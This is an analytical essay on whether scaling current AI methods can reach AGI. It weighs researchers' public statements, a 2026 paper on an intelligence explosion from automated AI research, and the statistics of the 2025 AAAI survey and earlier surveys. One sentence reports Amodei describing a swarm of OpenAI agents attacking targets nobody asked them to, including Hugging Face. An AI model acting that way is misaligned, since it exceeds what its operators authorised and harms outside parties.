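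Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian commentary, also objects that Pachocki turns a corporate strategy into something like a law of nature. He says that OpenAI realised around 2017 that it needed ever more computing power and should concentrate on the research that scaled most easily. The objection is unfair to his essay, which calls for slowing down, but it is partly right, because a company that chooses its research directions by how well they scale will mostly observe things that scale.

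Dario Amodei argues mainly from the trend in AI progress. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wrote that current improvements suggested AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling for laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which suggests he does not expect progress to stall.

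This is an extrapolation, persuasive because the trend has lasted so long, and not an argument that today's methods contain everything AGI needs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon, and that the case against it is a hunch that such a crude strategy can't produce superintelligence. That undersells the critics, who have evidence of failures and in some cases an explanation for them, though they mostly lack evidence that the failures will persist. Amodei's best example, on the other hand, is programming, where a computer can check much of the work automatically. LeCun accepts that LLMs excel at programming, and his doubts are about the physical world.

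### The paper on an intelligence explosion

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by 22 authors on 28 September 2026, is the fullest version of the argument about self-improvement. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, is also an author, so reinforcement learning's pioneers don't all draw Sutton's conclusion about where AI is heading.

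They begin with how much AI research is already automated. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a developer can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. 董 explains in *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, that AI research is also unusually well suited to automation. Code runs immediately, experiments return results quickly, and researchers can measure whether a model has improved without waiting for a chemical reaction or a factory.

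Whether progress would then accelerate depends on a quantity r, the returns to research effort. A simple model shows why r = 1 is the dividing line. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far doubles the effective AI workforce r times. To double the workforce once, effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but a workforce twice as large supplies effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes

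2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings come more and more slowly. 董 reports that the authors cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, from the history of three areas of AI research. In this model each doubling would then take between 11% and 28% less time than the last. The authors calculate that, if AI research were fully automatic and such returns continued, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

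The possible speed-up depends heavily on whether research is "fully automatic". If people still had to do a share h of the work, and machines did everything else instantly, research could go at most 1/h times as fast. A tenfold gain would require machines to take over at least 90% of the work. If Anthropic's 26% measured working time, which it may not, the speed-up would be at most 35%. The estimates of r also come from a time when people did the research, and nobody knows whether they would hold for millions of copies of the same system competing for the same chips. The authors themselves accept that an explosion isn't certain. InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists three obstacles they acknowledge: limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research.

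None of those three obstacles is a flaw in the method. The argument assumes only that current approaches are enough to automate AI research, which is a narrower requirement than being enough for AGI. If AGI takes two more breakthroughs, as Hassabis suspects, automated researchers might make them. So someone can accept claim 4 and still expect AGI soon.

A sceptic could reasonably reply, though, that finding a new learning principle may require the abilities that critics say are missing. If LLMs do badly on problems unlike their training data, they might automate the engineering, which is most of the labour, and still not find the new principle. Hassabis made much the same point at Davos about new conjectures. The disagreement is then about whether breakthroughs in AI come from rare ideas or from many ordinary experiments, and the history of deep learning contains examples of both.

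### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton is the most important example of a leading researcher who became more optimistic about AI's capabilities, although he is deeply pessimistic about the consequences. In September 2017, he told Axios that he was suspicious of back-propagation and that his advice was to "throw it all away and start again". His reasons were that he didn't think the brain worked that way and that people plainly learn without anyone labelling all their data.

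Geoffrey Hinton spent years looking for a substitute for backpropagation that a brain could plausibly use. In December 2022, he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer of a network learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, so no error signal has to travel backwards through the network.

A few months later, Hinton drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs had at most a trillion connections, against some 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any person. Perhaps, he said, it had "a much better learning algorithm than us". He added that digital systems can share what they learn, since a thousand copies of a network can study different material and combine the changes to their weights, whereas people have to explain things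 to each other in sentences. He had thought that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that month he put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton still thought that back-propagation was unlike the brain, but he no longer considered this a defect. Pretraining, which needs no labels, had also dealt with his other complaint. So he did reverse his position on whether current methods could be enough, and he had a reason for it.

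The reason is only partly convincing. GPT-4 had read vastly more than any person could in a lifetime, so it is unsurprising that it knew more facts. It knew an impressive amount for its number of connections, but not for the number of words it was trained on. Sutskever argues that people learn far more from far less data, and Hinton's comparison doesn't address this. Which measure matters more depends on whether developers run out of data before they run out of computing power.

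In September 2026, Hinton signed the paper on an intelligence explosion. 董 reports that Hinton wrote in a 3 October post that the idea is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Bengio also signed, though his position has shifted less. In 2019 he was describing what deep learning couldn't yet do, and he now warns about how quickly it may improve itself.

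### Has the field come round to Marcus?

Gary Marcus interprets the last few years in the opposite way. In March 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling wouldn't fix the weaknesses he had listed in 2018. Altman responded the following month with a joke about the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". After Sutton's interview in September 2025, Marcus declared the game over for pure LLMs, and he treated Karpathy's interview in October and Sutskever's in November as further confirmation. He argues that people who ignored or mocked him have conceded, because they now name the same weaknesses and say that scaling isn't enough.

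Marcus's best support comes from Sutton, who publicly credited him that autumn with arguing the limits of LLMs early and well. Sutton and LeCun both accept all four claims. But in a 2022 essay replying to Marcus, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that neural networks can learn to manipulate symbols, so nobody needs to build the symbols in. LeCun agrees with Marcus that LLMs are inadequate but has never accepted his view of what to do about it.

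The other researchers provide weaker evidence. Sutskever accepts claims 3 and 4, but he corrected reports that he expected progress to stall, and he thinks deep learning can do anything. Hassabis accepted claim 4 at Davos with a "maybe", a month after saying that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. Karpathy conceded only claim 1. He wrote after his interview that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with what he called a rising tide of "AI deniers and skeptics", so he had hardly joined the skeptics. Altman's remark in Cambridge is not a useful concession because he said something close to the opposite 14 months later.

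Marcus has a better argument in the systems that companies have built. In July 2025, he pointed out that the leading models write and run computer code while they answer questions. Code is symbolic in his sense, so he concludes that developers have adopted his hybrid without admitting it. Critics can reply that using a calculator doesn't give a person a different kind of mind, and that the network itself learns when to use the tool. Marcus was right if a hybrid is any system that contains both a network and explicit rules. In 2018, though, he wanted designers to build the rules of reasoning into the system, and they mostly haven't.

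Researchers can also say that scaling isn't enough without being sceptics. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) deny that scaling a single model is sufficient for AGI, but argue that systems of cooperating agents are a foreseeable way to get there. They cite the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code as early examples. They reason that one model must compromise between tasks, whereas a router can send each task to a specialist. Their mathematical argument favours the specialists because it assumes a nearly perfect router and gives the single model no information about how the tasks differ. Still, these researchers accept a version of claim 3 and reject claim 4, so Marcus couldn't fairly count them on his side.

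### What public statements can establish

A statement is good evidence of what one person thought on one date. The date matters a lot in Altman's case, because an accurate quotation from 2023 could support the claim that AGI needs a breakthrough, while one from 2025 could support the opposite claim.

Reports often change the meaning of a statement by shortening it. The September paper warns that once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* quotes it in Romanian. The headline of Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*, omits the condition. The headline of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, replaces it with a weaker one. This is a serious change, because the authors think AI already contributes to its own improvement. Reports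 also get facts wrong. Amodei described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* instead described an agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Almost everyone worth quoting has money at stake. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), citing Reuters. One rise proves little about his motives, and a chief executive who only wanted to please investors would probably not ask for legal limits on his own product. But his forecast that AI will soon surpass people is also a forecast about his company's revenue. The critics have financial interests too, since Sutskever and LeCun have raised money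 on the premise that the leading companies are missing something. The September paper presents its authors' own views, not their employers', as Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) notes, though Pachocki and Clark still work in the industry it describes. Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them, as Hinton did when he left his post at Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

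Individual quotations, however carefully handled, don't represent the field, because journalists prefer famous speakers and hardly any of the many thousands of researchers who publish give interviews. Joint papers are also selective, because their organisers invite people who are likely to agree with them. Hinton and Bengio signed the September paper, but LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, had no part in it.

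## The 2025 AAAI survey on scaling and general intelligence

The most cited survey result on the wider field's views comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. In the survey accompanying its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

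That is a clear majority of those who answered, but how many did is uncertain because respondents could skip whole groups of questions. Much of the press coverage gives the impression that all 475 respondents answered this one, and the coverage also tends to change the question.

### The panel and the survey

According to AAAI (2025), Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the society's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to work on the report with her. They met mostly online between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and produced 17 chapters, on subjects from reasoning to geopolitics. Each chapter gives the panel's view of its subject and then summarises what survey respondents thought.

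The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists shortcomings of current systems, such as poor long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past events and weak causal reasoning. The list is close to the one Hassabis gave at Davos. It comes from the researchers who wrote the AAAI report, so it doesn't show which limits the survey's respondents had in mind.

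The panel was broad, but it wasn't a cross-section of the people who build LLMs. No member listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and several were known for work in older branches of AI. Eugene Freuder, for example, is known for constraint programming, in which a program searches for values that satisfy explicit conditions. The contributors to the AGI chapter were not all sceptics, however. Bengio and Norvig helped with it from outside the panel, and Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI already existed.

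Rossi also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff prepared and sent out a survey. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19%, or about 90 people, gave corporate research. About 20% were students. North America supplied 53% of the respondents, Asia 20% and Europe 19%. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

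### What "scaling up current AI approaches" could mean

AAAI's summary combines "unlikely" and "very unlikely" into one figure, so it doesn't show how many people chose each answer, or how the remaining 24% divided. "Unlikely" is also broad enough that a researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI might choose the same answer as one who gives it 2%, although a 30% chance would be a very good reason to take scaling seriously.

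Of the four claims, the question covers claim 3 and part of claim 4. A respondent who answers "unlikely" doubts that scaling will be enough, but doesn't say what else AGI needs. LeCun, Hassabis and even Liao and colleagues, who expect cooperating agents to reach AGI, could all have given that answer. AAAI takes the answers to suggest doubts that current machine-learning paradigms are enough for general intelligence. That is a reasonable guess about many of the respondents, but it goes beyond the question they were asked.

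"Current approaches" was also unusually ambiguous that winter, because reasoning models were new and nobody had settled whether giving a model more time to think counts as scaling. A developer who spends ten times as much on a reasoning model's reinforcement learning or thinking time is plainly scaling something, though Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, treats extra thinking time as one of the cheaper alternatives to scaling. Respondents who took the phrase to mean only pretraining would have been rejecting a narrower claim than those who included everything developers were doing.

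The term "AGI" is no clearer. Rossi told Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". Journalists had to define it for their readers, and their definitions differ. Landymore describes AGI as a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, while Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* defines it by the ability to learn as effectively as humans do.

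The survey's timing also matters because everyone answered before GPT-5 and the systems of 2026 were released. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) announced the report on 7 March. The preceding months had been discouraging for believers in scaling. Landymore recalls reports from November 2024 that OpenAI's next language model was improving less than its predecessors had, and not at all in some areas. A month later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the easy gains were over, though he saw no reason to stop scaling.

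### How many people answered

The survey grouped its questions by theme, and respondents chose which themes to answer, so each theme had a smaller group of respondents than the whole survey. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, usually a robot, that acts in the physical world. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of AAAI's report, gives 36% for the questions on how people perceive AI.

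One can also use the decimals in the percentages to work out how many people answered other blocks of questions. In the chapter on AI agents, 68.86% of respondents saw potential in using groups of LLM agents for collaborative problem-solving, 54.49% saw it in distributed decision-making, and 29.34% used LLMs as their technique for building agents. These are 115, 91 and 49 people out of 167. In the same way, the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter fit 160 people, and those in the reasoning chapter fit 262.

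| Question block | People who answered | Share of the 475 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 262 (from the decimals) | just over 55% |
| Perception and reality | about 171 | 36% |
| AI agents | 167 (from the decimals) | 35% |
| Ethics and safety | 160 (from the decimals) | 34% |
| Embodied AI | about 147 | 31% |
| AGI | unknown | unknown |

The table omits the most important number, which is how many people answered the question behind the 76% figure. AAAI's sentence about the 76% doesn't include it, and neither does the press coverage. The AGI percentages are reported as whole numbers, so there are no decimals from which to estimate it. More people may have answered the AGI questions than the robotics ones, because AGI is a more popular subject, but nothing here confirms this.

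An example shows how much depends on this. The usual margin of error for a percentage, at the 95% level, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who answered. With p = 0.76 and n = 475, the margin is about 3.8 percentage points. If only 36% of respondents answered the AGI block, as with perception, then n is 171 and the margin grows to about 6.4 points. The true figure would then lie between roughly 70% and 82%, which is still a large majority.

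But in that case only some 130 people expressed the doubt, or 27% of the 475. Depending on how many of the 304 people who skipped the block had the same doubt, the proportion among all respondents could be anywhere from 27% to 91%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who skipped the block, but it needn't be a strong one. The doubters would still be a majority of the 475 if a little more than 35% of those 304 agreed with them. If as many people answered the AGI block as the one on reasoning, about 199 were doubters, and fewer than one in five of those who skipped it would have to agree to make a majority.

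### Why the margin of error leaves out the main problem

A margin of error measures how far a survey result might stray from the truth by chance, assuming that the surveyors picked people at random and all of them answered. AAAI's respondents chose whether to open the survey and which blocks of questions to answer. If people with one opinion were more likely to answer than people with another, the result has non-response bias, which the margin of error doesn't measure.

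Suppose, for illustration, that the AAAI community is evenly split about scaling, and that 30% of the doubters answer the question but only 10% of the others do. Then 75% of the answers will come from doubters. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error to about a third of its size, but 75% of the answers would still come from doubters, who are only half of the community.

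For an evenly divided community to produce a 76% result, doubters would have to be about three times as likely to answer as everybody else. If they were twice as likely, the true share of doubters would be about 61%. People with strong feelings do fill in more surveys, but a threefold difference is a lot to assume. Most of the AAAI community therefore probably did doubt in early 2025 that scaling would be enough, though the survey is much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 76%.

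The direction of the bias is unknown. Enthusiasts and critics who are tired of hearing about LLMs both have a motive to answer questions about AGI, while people who think AGI is a silly idea may skip them. In its chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns that the respondents were self-selected and that readers must keep this bias in mind. It is less careful in the factuality chapter, where it writes that "most scientists are pessimistic", apparently based on answers to that chapter's own optional block of questions.

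None of this addresses how AAAI's community differs from the rest of machine learning. Few respondents worked at companies, so few can have worked at the ones that train the largest models. That may make them more independent, less well informed, or both.

### What the other answers add

The answers on reasoning come closest to showing what respondents think current methods lack. AAAI reports that 61.8% of the 262 people who answered put the minimum share of symbolic methods needed for human-level reasoning at half or more, including 24.8% who put it at three-quarters or more. The remaining 38.2% put it at a quarter or less.

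The 61.8% suggests that most of these respondents thought symbolic methods would play a large part, but it may not be strong support for Marcus's hybrid, because it is hard to say what counts as half of a reasoning system. Scientific American gives AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad geometry problems, as a good example of a system that combines neural networks and symbolic AI. Its neural network suggests new points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program deduces what follows from them. One could call it mostly symbolic, because the symbolic program does all of the deducing, or mostly neural, because the program often gets stuck without the network's suggestions. Respondents asked for a percentage had to decide for themselves how to measure it.

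Of those who answered, 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and people who study reasoning in the AAAI tradition are more likely than most to know and like symbolic methods. Even so, only 23.7% thought that a process needs a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% required it to guarantee correct results. So the respondents wanted symbolic methods included but did not share the panel's enthusiasm for proof. The chapter's chairs suggest doing more to explain the value of formal methods.

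Around 60% of respondents disagreed that factuality (not stating falsehoods) or trustworthiness would soon be solved. As with hallucination in general, this doesn't mean they think scaling can't solve either problem. They may also have had very different ideas of "soon", and 59% thought trustworthiness was ill-defined. Their answers about remedies are more informative. To improve factuality, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, compared with 70% for external fact-checking tools. For trustworthiness, 77% gave new architectures that rating. These respondents seem to accept a form of claim 2, that today's architecture is part of the problem. But their favourite remedy is a better neural network, which fits the views of LeCun or Bengio at least as well as those of Marcus.

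The survey questions on embodied AI bear on the dispute between LeCun and Sutton about learning by watching versus learning by doing. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. The accompanying chapter, chaired by the roboticist Alan Mackworth, supports Sutton's view that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. But it identifies no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond, so its criticism of current methods doesn't come from pessimism about AI.

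AAAI reports that, of everyone who answered the perception block, 79% disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality", and 32% disagreed strongly. The statement doesn't specify whose perception it means or in which direction it is wrong, so someone who thinks the public badly underestimates AI should disagree too. AAAI concludes that respondents found perceptions overblown. The other answers make that likely for most of them, since 74% agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. But that answer was encouraged by the wording of the question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which presupposes that there is a mismatch and that it does harm.

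The chapter also contains a small arithmetic error in a question about keeping a public record of AI predictions. It gives the total in favour as 59%, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who agreed strongly add up to 69%. The error does not affect the 76% figure, but it is a reason not to rely on the survey's percentages being exact.

Teun van der Weij, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 77% of respondents to the AGI block prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. He sees this as a lack of consensus on AGI as the main goal. The result is not evidence of whether scaling works, since someone who expected AGI within three years might be especially keen to put that balance first.

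According to The Decoder, 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought the public should control AGI systems that private companies develop. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* mentions that some opponents of a halt may have thought it unenforceable. Given the 82% result, many respondents evidently took AGI seriously enough to care who controls it, even though they didn't expect scaling to produce it.

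### How the result became a "dead end"

Live Science wrote that 76% of the 475 researchers considered "the scaling up of large language models" unlikely to achieve AGI. The survey question covered all current approaches, and the number of people who answered it was quite possibly not 475. LLMs were the most prominent of these approaches, but the others included robots that learn by reinforcement and systems that combine several techniques. Anyone who thinks that scaling every current approach will fail must also think that scaling LLMs will fail, so Live Science's wording doesn't necessarily exaggerate the doubt. But it omits the respondents' doubt about the alternatives available at the time.

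Live Science then exaggerates the result by saying that most of the researchers believe technology companies "have arrived at a dead end", a phrase its headline applies to current AI models. The phrase implies that the current approach has to be abandoned. LeCun and Sutton take that view of LLMs, but a person who thinks the approach needs additions could have given the same answer in the survey. Live Science also introduces the 79% from the perception block with the words "for these reasons", after a paragraph on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had matched expensive American models at much lower cost, although the perception question did not mention DeepSeek or scaling.

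Landymore reports the question accurately, but under a headline in which a majority of researchers say that the industry is "pouring billions into a dead end". The researchers had only given an opinion on whether scaling would produce AGI. Companies may have other reasons to build data centres, since a model that never becomes AGI can still earn a great deal of money.

TechSpot rewords the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models. This is close to what researchers usually mean by scaling, and many respondents probably understood the question that way. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* begins with "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. The mistake makes individual survey answers look like something closer to a panel's joint conclusion. Fortune's (2025)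 article saying that a majority of academics back LeCun quotes the question correctly but overlooks that about a third of the respondents weren't mainly affiliated with academia.

Coverage of symbolic methods describes the survey result differently. Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, writes that AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, and that the vast majority said no. Brodsky similarly writes that most respondents believe deep learning alone isn't enough. This is a much stronger opinion than the one behind the 76%. LeCun and Sutskever, for example, think current methods will fall short but don't object to neural networks. The 61.8% figure is closer, but it concerns human-level reasoning and comes from the reasoning block, whose respondents may not be the same people who answered on AGI.

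Not all of this is the journalists' fault. The quotable sentence in AAAI's report gives a percentage without the number of people it is based on, and 475 is the obvious number to assume. At least one outlet, RTInsights, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey and saw "cautious optimism".

### What members of the panel think

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the panel, used some of the strongest language in the coverage. He told New Scientist, in remarks Landymore quotes, that it had become obvious about a year earlier that the benefits of conventional scaling "had plateaued". He told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down".

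Russell also gives an explanation, which the survey left no room for. He says that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass from input to output through a fixed number of steps. In his view, circuits are bad at representing concepts. They have to be enormous to represent one even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", so they need vast amounts of data and have gaps where the table has no entry. His evidence is that ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. In Go, connected stones form a group, which can wind across the whole board. A short program can trace a group of any length by repeating one step, but a circuit has a limited number of steps and must learn the longer shapes piece by piece.

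This argument amounts to all four claims, and unlike the 76% figure, it can be checked. Its weak point is the word "feedforward". An LLM produces one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the system as a whole repeats its steps even though the network inside it doesn't. Reasoning models depend on this repetition, and Live Science itself notes that they answer more accurately than their predecessors. Russell could reply that writing down intermediate steps doesn't improve the concepts the network uses to write them, but then the fixed number of steps would no longer be the obstacle.

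Rossi is milder. She told Brodsky that some models can solve Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do, and she regards this inconsistency as a limit of deep learning. She proposes having a language model suggest an answer and a symbolic component check whether it makes sense. Her employer, IBM, has a research project on this combination, so she also has a professional interest in it.

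Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another panel member, spoke to Live Science about financial returns rather than AGI. He said that big technological advances have taken 10 to 20 years to show large returns and that the first companies often fail. He expected many generative AI start-ups to fail too, but some to be "wildly successful", which suggests that he does not see the technology as a dead end.

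The panel returned to AGI in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), a video discussion published on 12 December. Rossi moderated, and the speakers were Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Holger Hoos, who holds posts at Aachen and Leiden. AIhub released the video without a transcript or written summary, so the spring interviews are easier to quote. Hoos had co-chaired the reasoning chapter, which describes LLMs' progress as impressive and identifies a need for more research to guarantee that their reasoning is correct. The chapter's questions for future research include whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

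## Other surveys and interviews about methods

AAAI asked one community about scaling in the months before March 2025. Other researchers had been asking the field related questions since 2012. The wording differed each time, so the results can't be combined into a trend, but they show which methods people preferred at the time and how opinion differs between companies and universities.

### Neural networks in fourth place

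*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the results of a questionnaire that the two philosophers sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and about which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing it. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 options.

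| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that combine several abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
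| Other methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, behind three approaches that start from the study of the mind or brain. That was a respectable result for the time, because most of the field had not yet switched to them. The first questionnaires went out in November 2012, only weeks after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hardware and data came fifth and sixth. Together with neural networks, they make up what people now call scaling. At most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three, and the published figures don't show how many did.

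These answers don't show whether respondents thought any approach would be enough. Respondents ticked nearly five options on average, so many of them probably expected a combination. The result closest to claim 4 is that a third ticked "completely unknown" methods, but they were saying only that such methods might contribute.

Müller and Bostrom themselves attach little weight to the list. They included the question partly to get people thinking about what a human-level machine would involve before asking for a date, and they call the options an "eclectic mix" whose details don't matter much. The answers also contain an oddity. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but on the next question only seven said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. At least 23 of the 30 therefore either gave a year for something they had just called impossible or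 left the question blank. (The figure for Bayesian nets looks wrong as well, because no whole number of people out of about 170 comes to 2.6%. It may be a slip for 26%.)

The sample was lopsided, with 72 of the 170 responses coming from people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known philosophical critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. The imbalance matters less for the question about approaches, because Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference among their four groups. That difference was over whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the conference group chose, compared with none of the most cited authors.

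### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers on ongoing controversies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which LLMs came. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. It targeted people who had written at least two papers for the main NLP venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who met that condition, 327 took part, or about 5%.

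Of the respondents who took a side, 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with whatever computing power and data could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". This statement is close to the question AAAI asked later.

The wording affects this figure. "Any" makes the statement easy to reject, since somebody who expects scaling to solve every problem but one ought to disagree. "This century" makes it easier to accept, because it allows for computers vastly larger than those of 2022. The statement is also only about NLP, so it covers claim 3 for one field and doesn't address AGI. Of the same respondents, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards AGI. Many of them must have thought that scaling was making real progress but wouldn't be enough, which is roughly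 what Hassabis said at Davos in 2026.

Respondents agreed much less about what else the field needed. Half thought that explicit representations of language structure, taken from linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong "inductive biases" designed by experts, which are assumptions that people build into a system to steer what it learns. The statement about scaling was rejected by 83%, so at least about a third of respondents rejected it without thinking linguistic structure necessary. Marcus and Sutskever differ in the same way. Both say that scaling won't be enough, but only Marcus wants to build the structure in.

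Michael and colleagues also report an almost even split, 51% to 49%, on whether language models understand language. That summary is looser than the statement respondents saw, which said that *some* model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, *could* understand language "in some non-trivial sense". A person could agree with that and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed a model to train on images and other kinds of data too, so for some respondents the obstacle was training only on text, as it is for LeCun. The surveyors deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the community should, so some of the disagreement must be about what the word means.

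The regional differences on this question were large. In the United States 61% agreed, in Europe 31%. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional society. The published figures imply that about 37% of respondents outside the United States agreed. If one reweights the answers to match the society's membership, the total becomes

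0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%,

so a narrow majority becomes a narrow minority. The adjustment is rough, because researchers in Asia, who are badly underrepresented in the survey, may not think like those in Europe. For a question this evenly balanced, though, the choice of sample can decide which side wins. The 17% on scaling is much too far from the middle for a correction of that size to change the verdict.

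### What language researchers believed about each other

After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict what percentage of their peers would agree. Respondents chose one of five brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the surveyors averaged the midpoints of the chosen brackets. For the statement about scaling, the average prediction was 47% but only 17% agreed, and no other item in the survey had a larger gap.

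| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Most work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
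| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

The gap suggests that the field believed itself keener on scaling than it was, but guessing explains part of it. A respondent with no idea what colleagues think will pick a middle bracket or pick at random, and either habit pulls the average prediction towards 50%. In the table, the true figures run from 17% to 88%, while the predictions stay between 36% and 65%. Respondents would have overestimated support for any very unpopular opinion, whatever its subject.

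The answers on linguistic structure help show whether respondents were guessing or were mistaken about their colleagues' views. Agreement there was 50%, so pure guesswork should have produced an average prediction of about 50%. Instead, the average prediction was at least 12 points too low, as it was for expert-designed biases. Respondents did underestimate their colleagues' interest in structure, perhaps because they believed everyone else had turned to scaling, but the misperception was probably smaller than 30 points.

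Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents overestimated support for scaling because public discussion of the newest large models didn't reflect what the community thought. Enthusiasts for scaling may have been louder or better known. The respondents who were completely sure of their predictions had the largest average error of any group.

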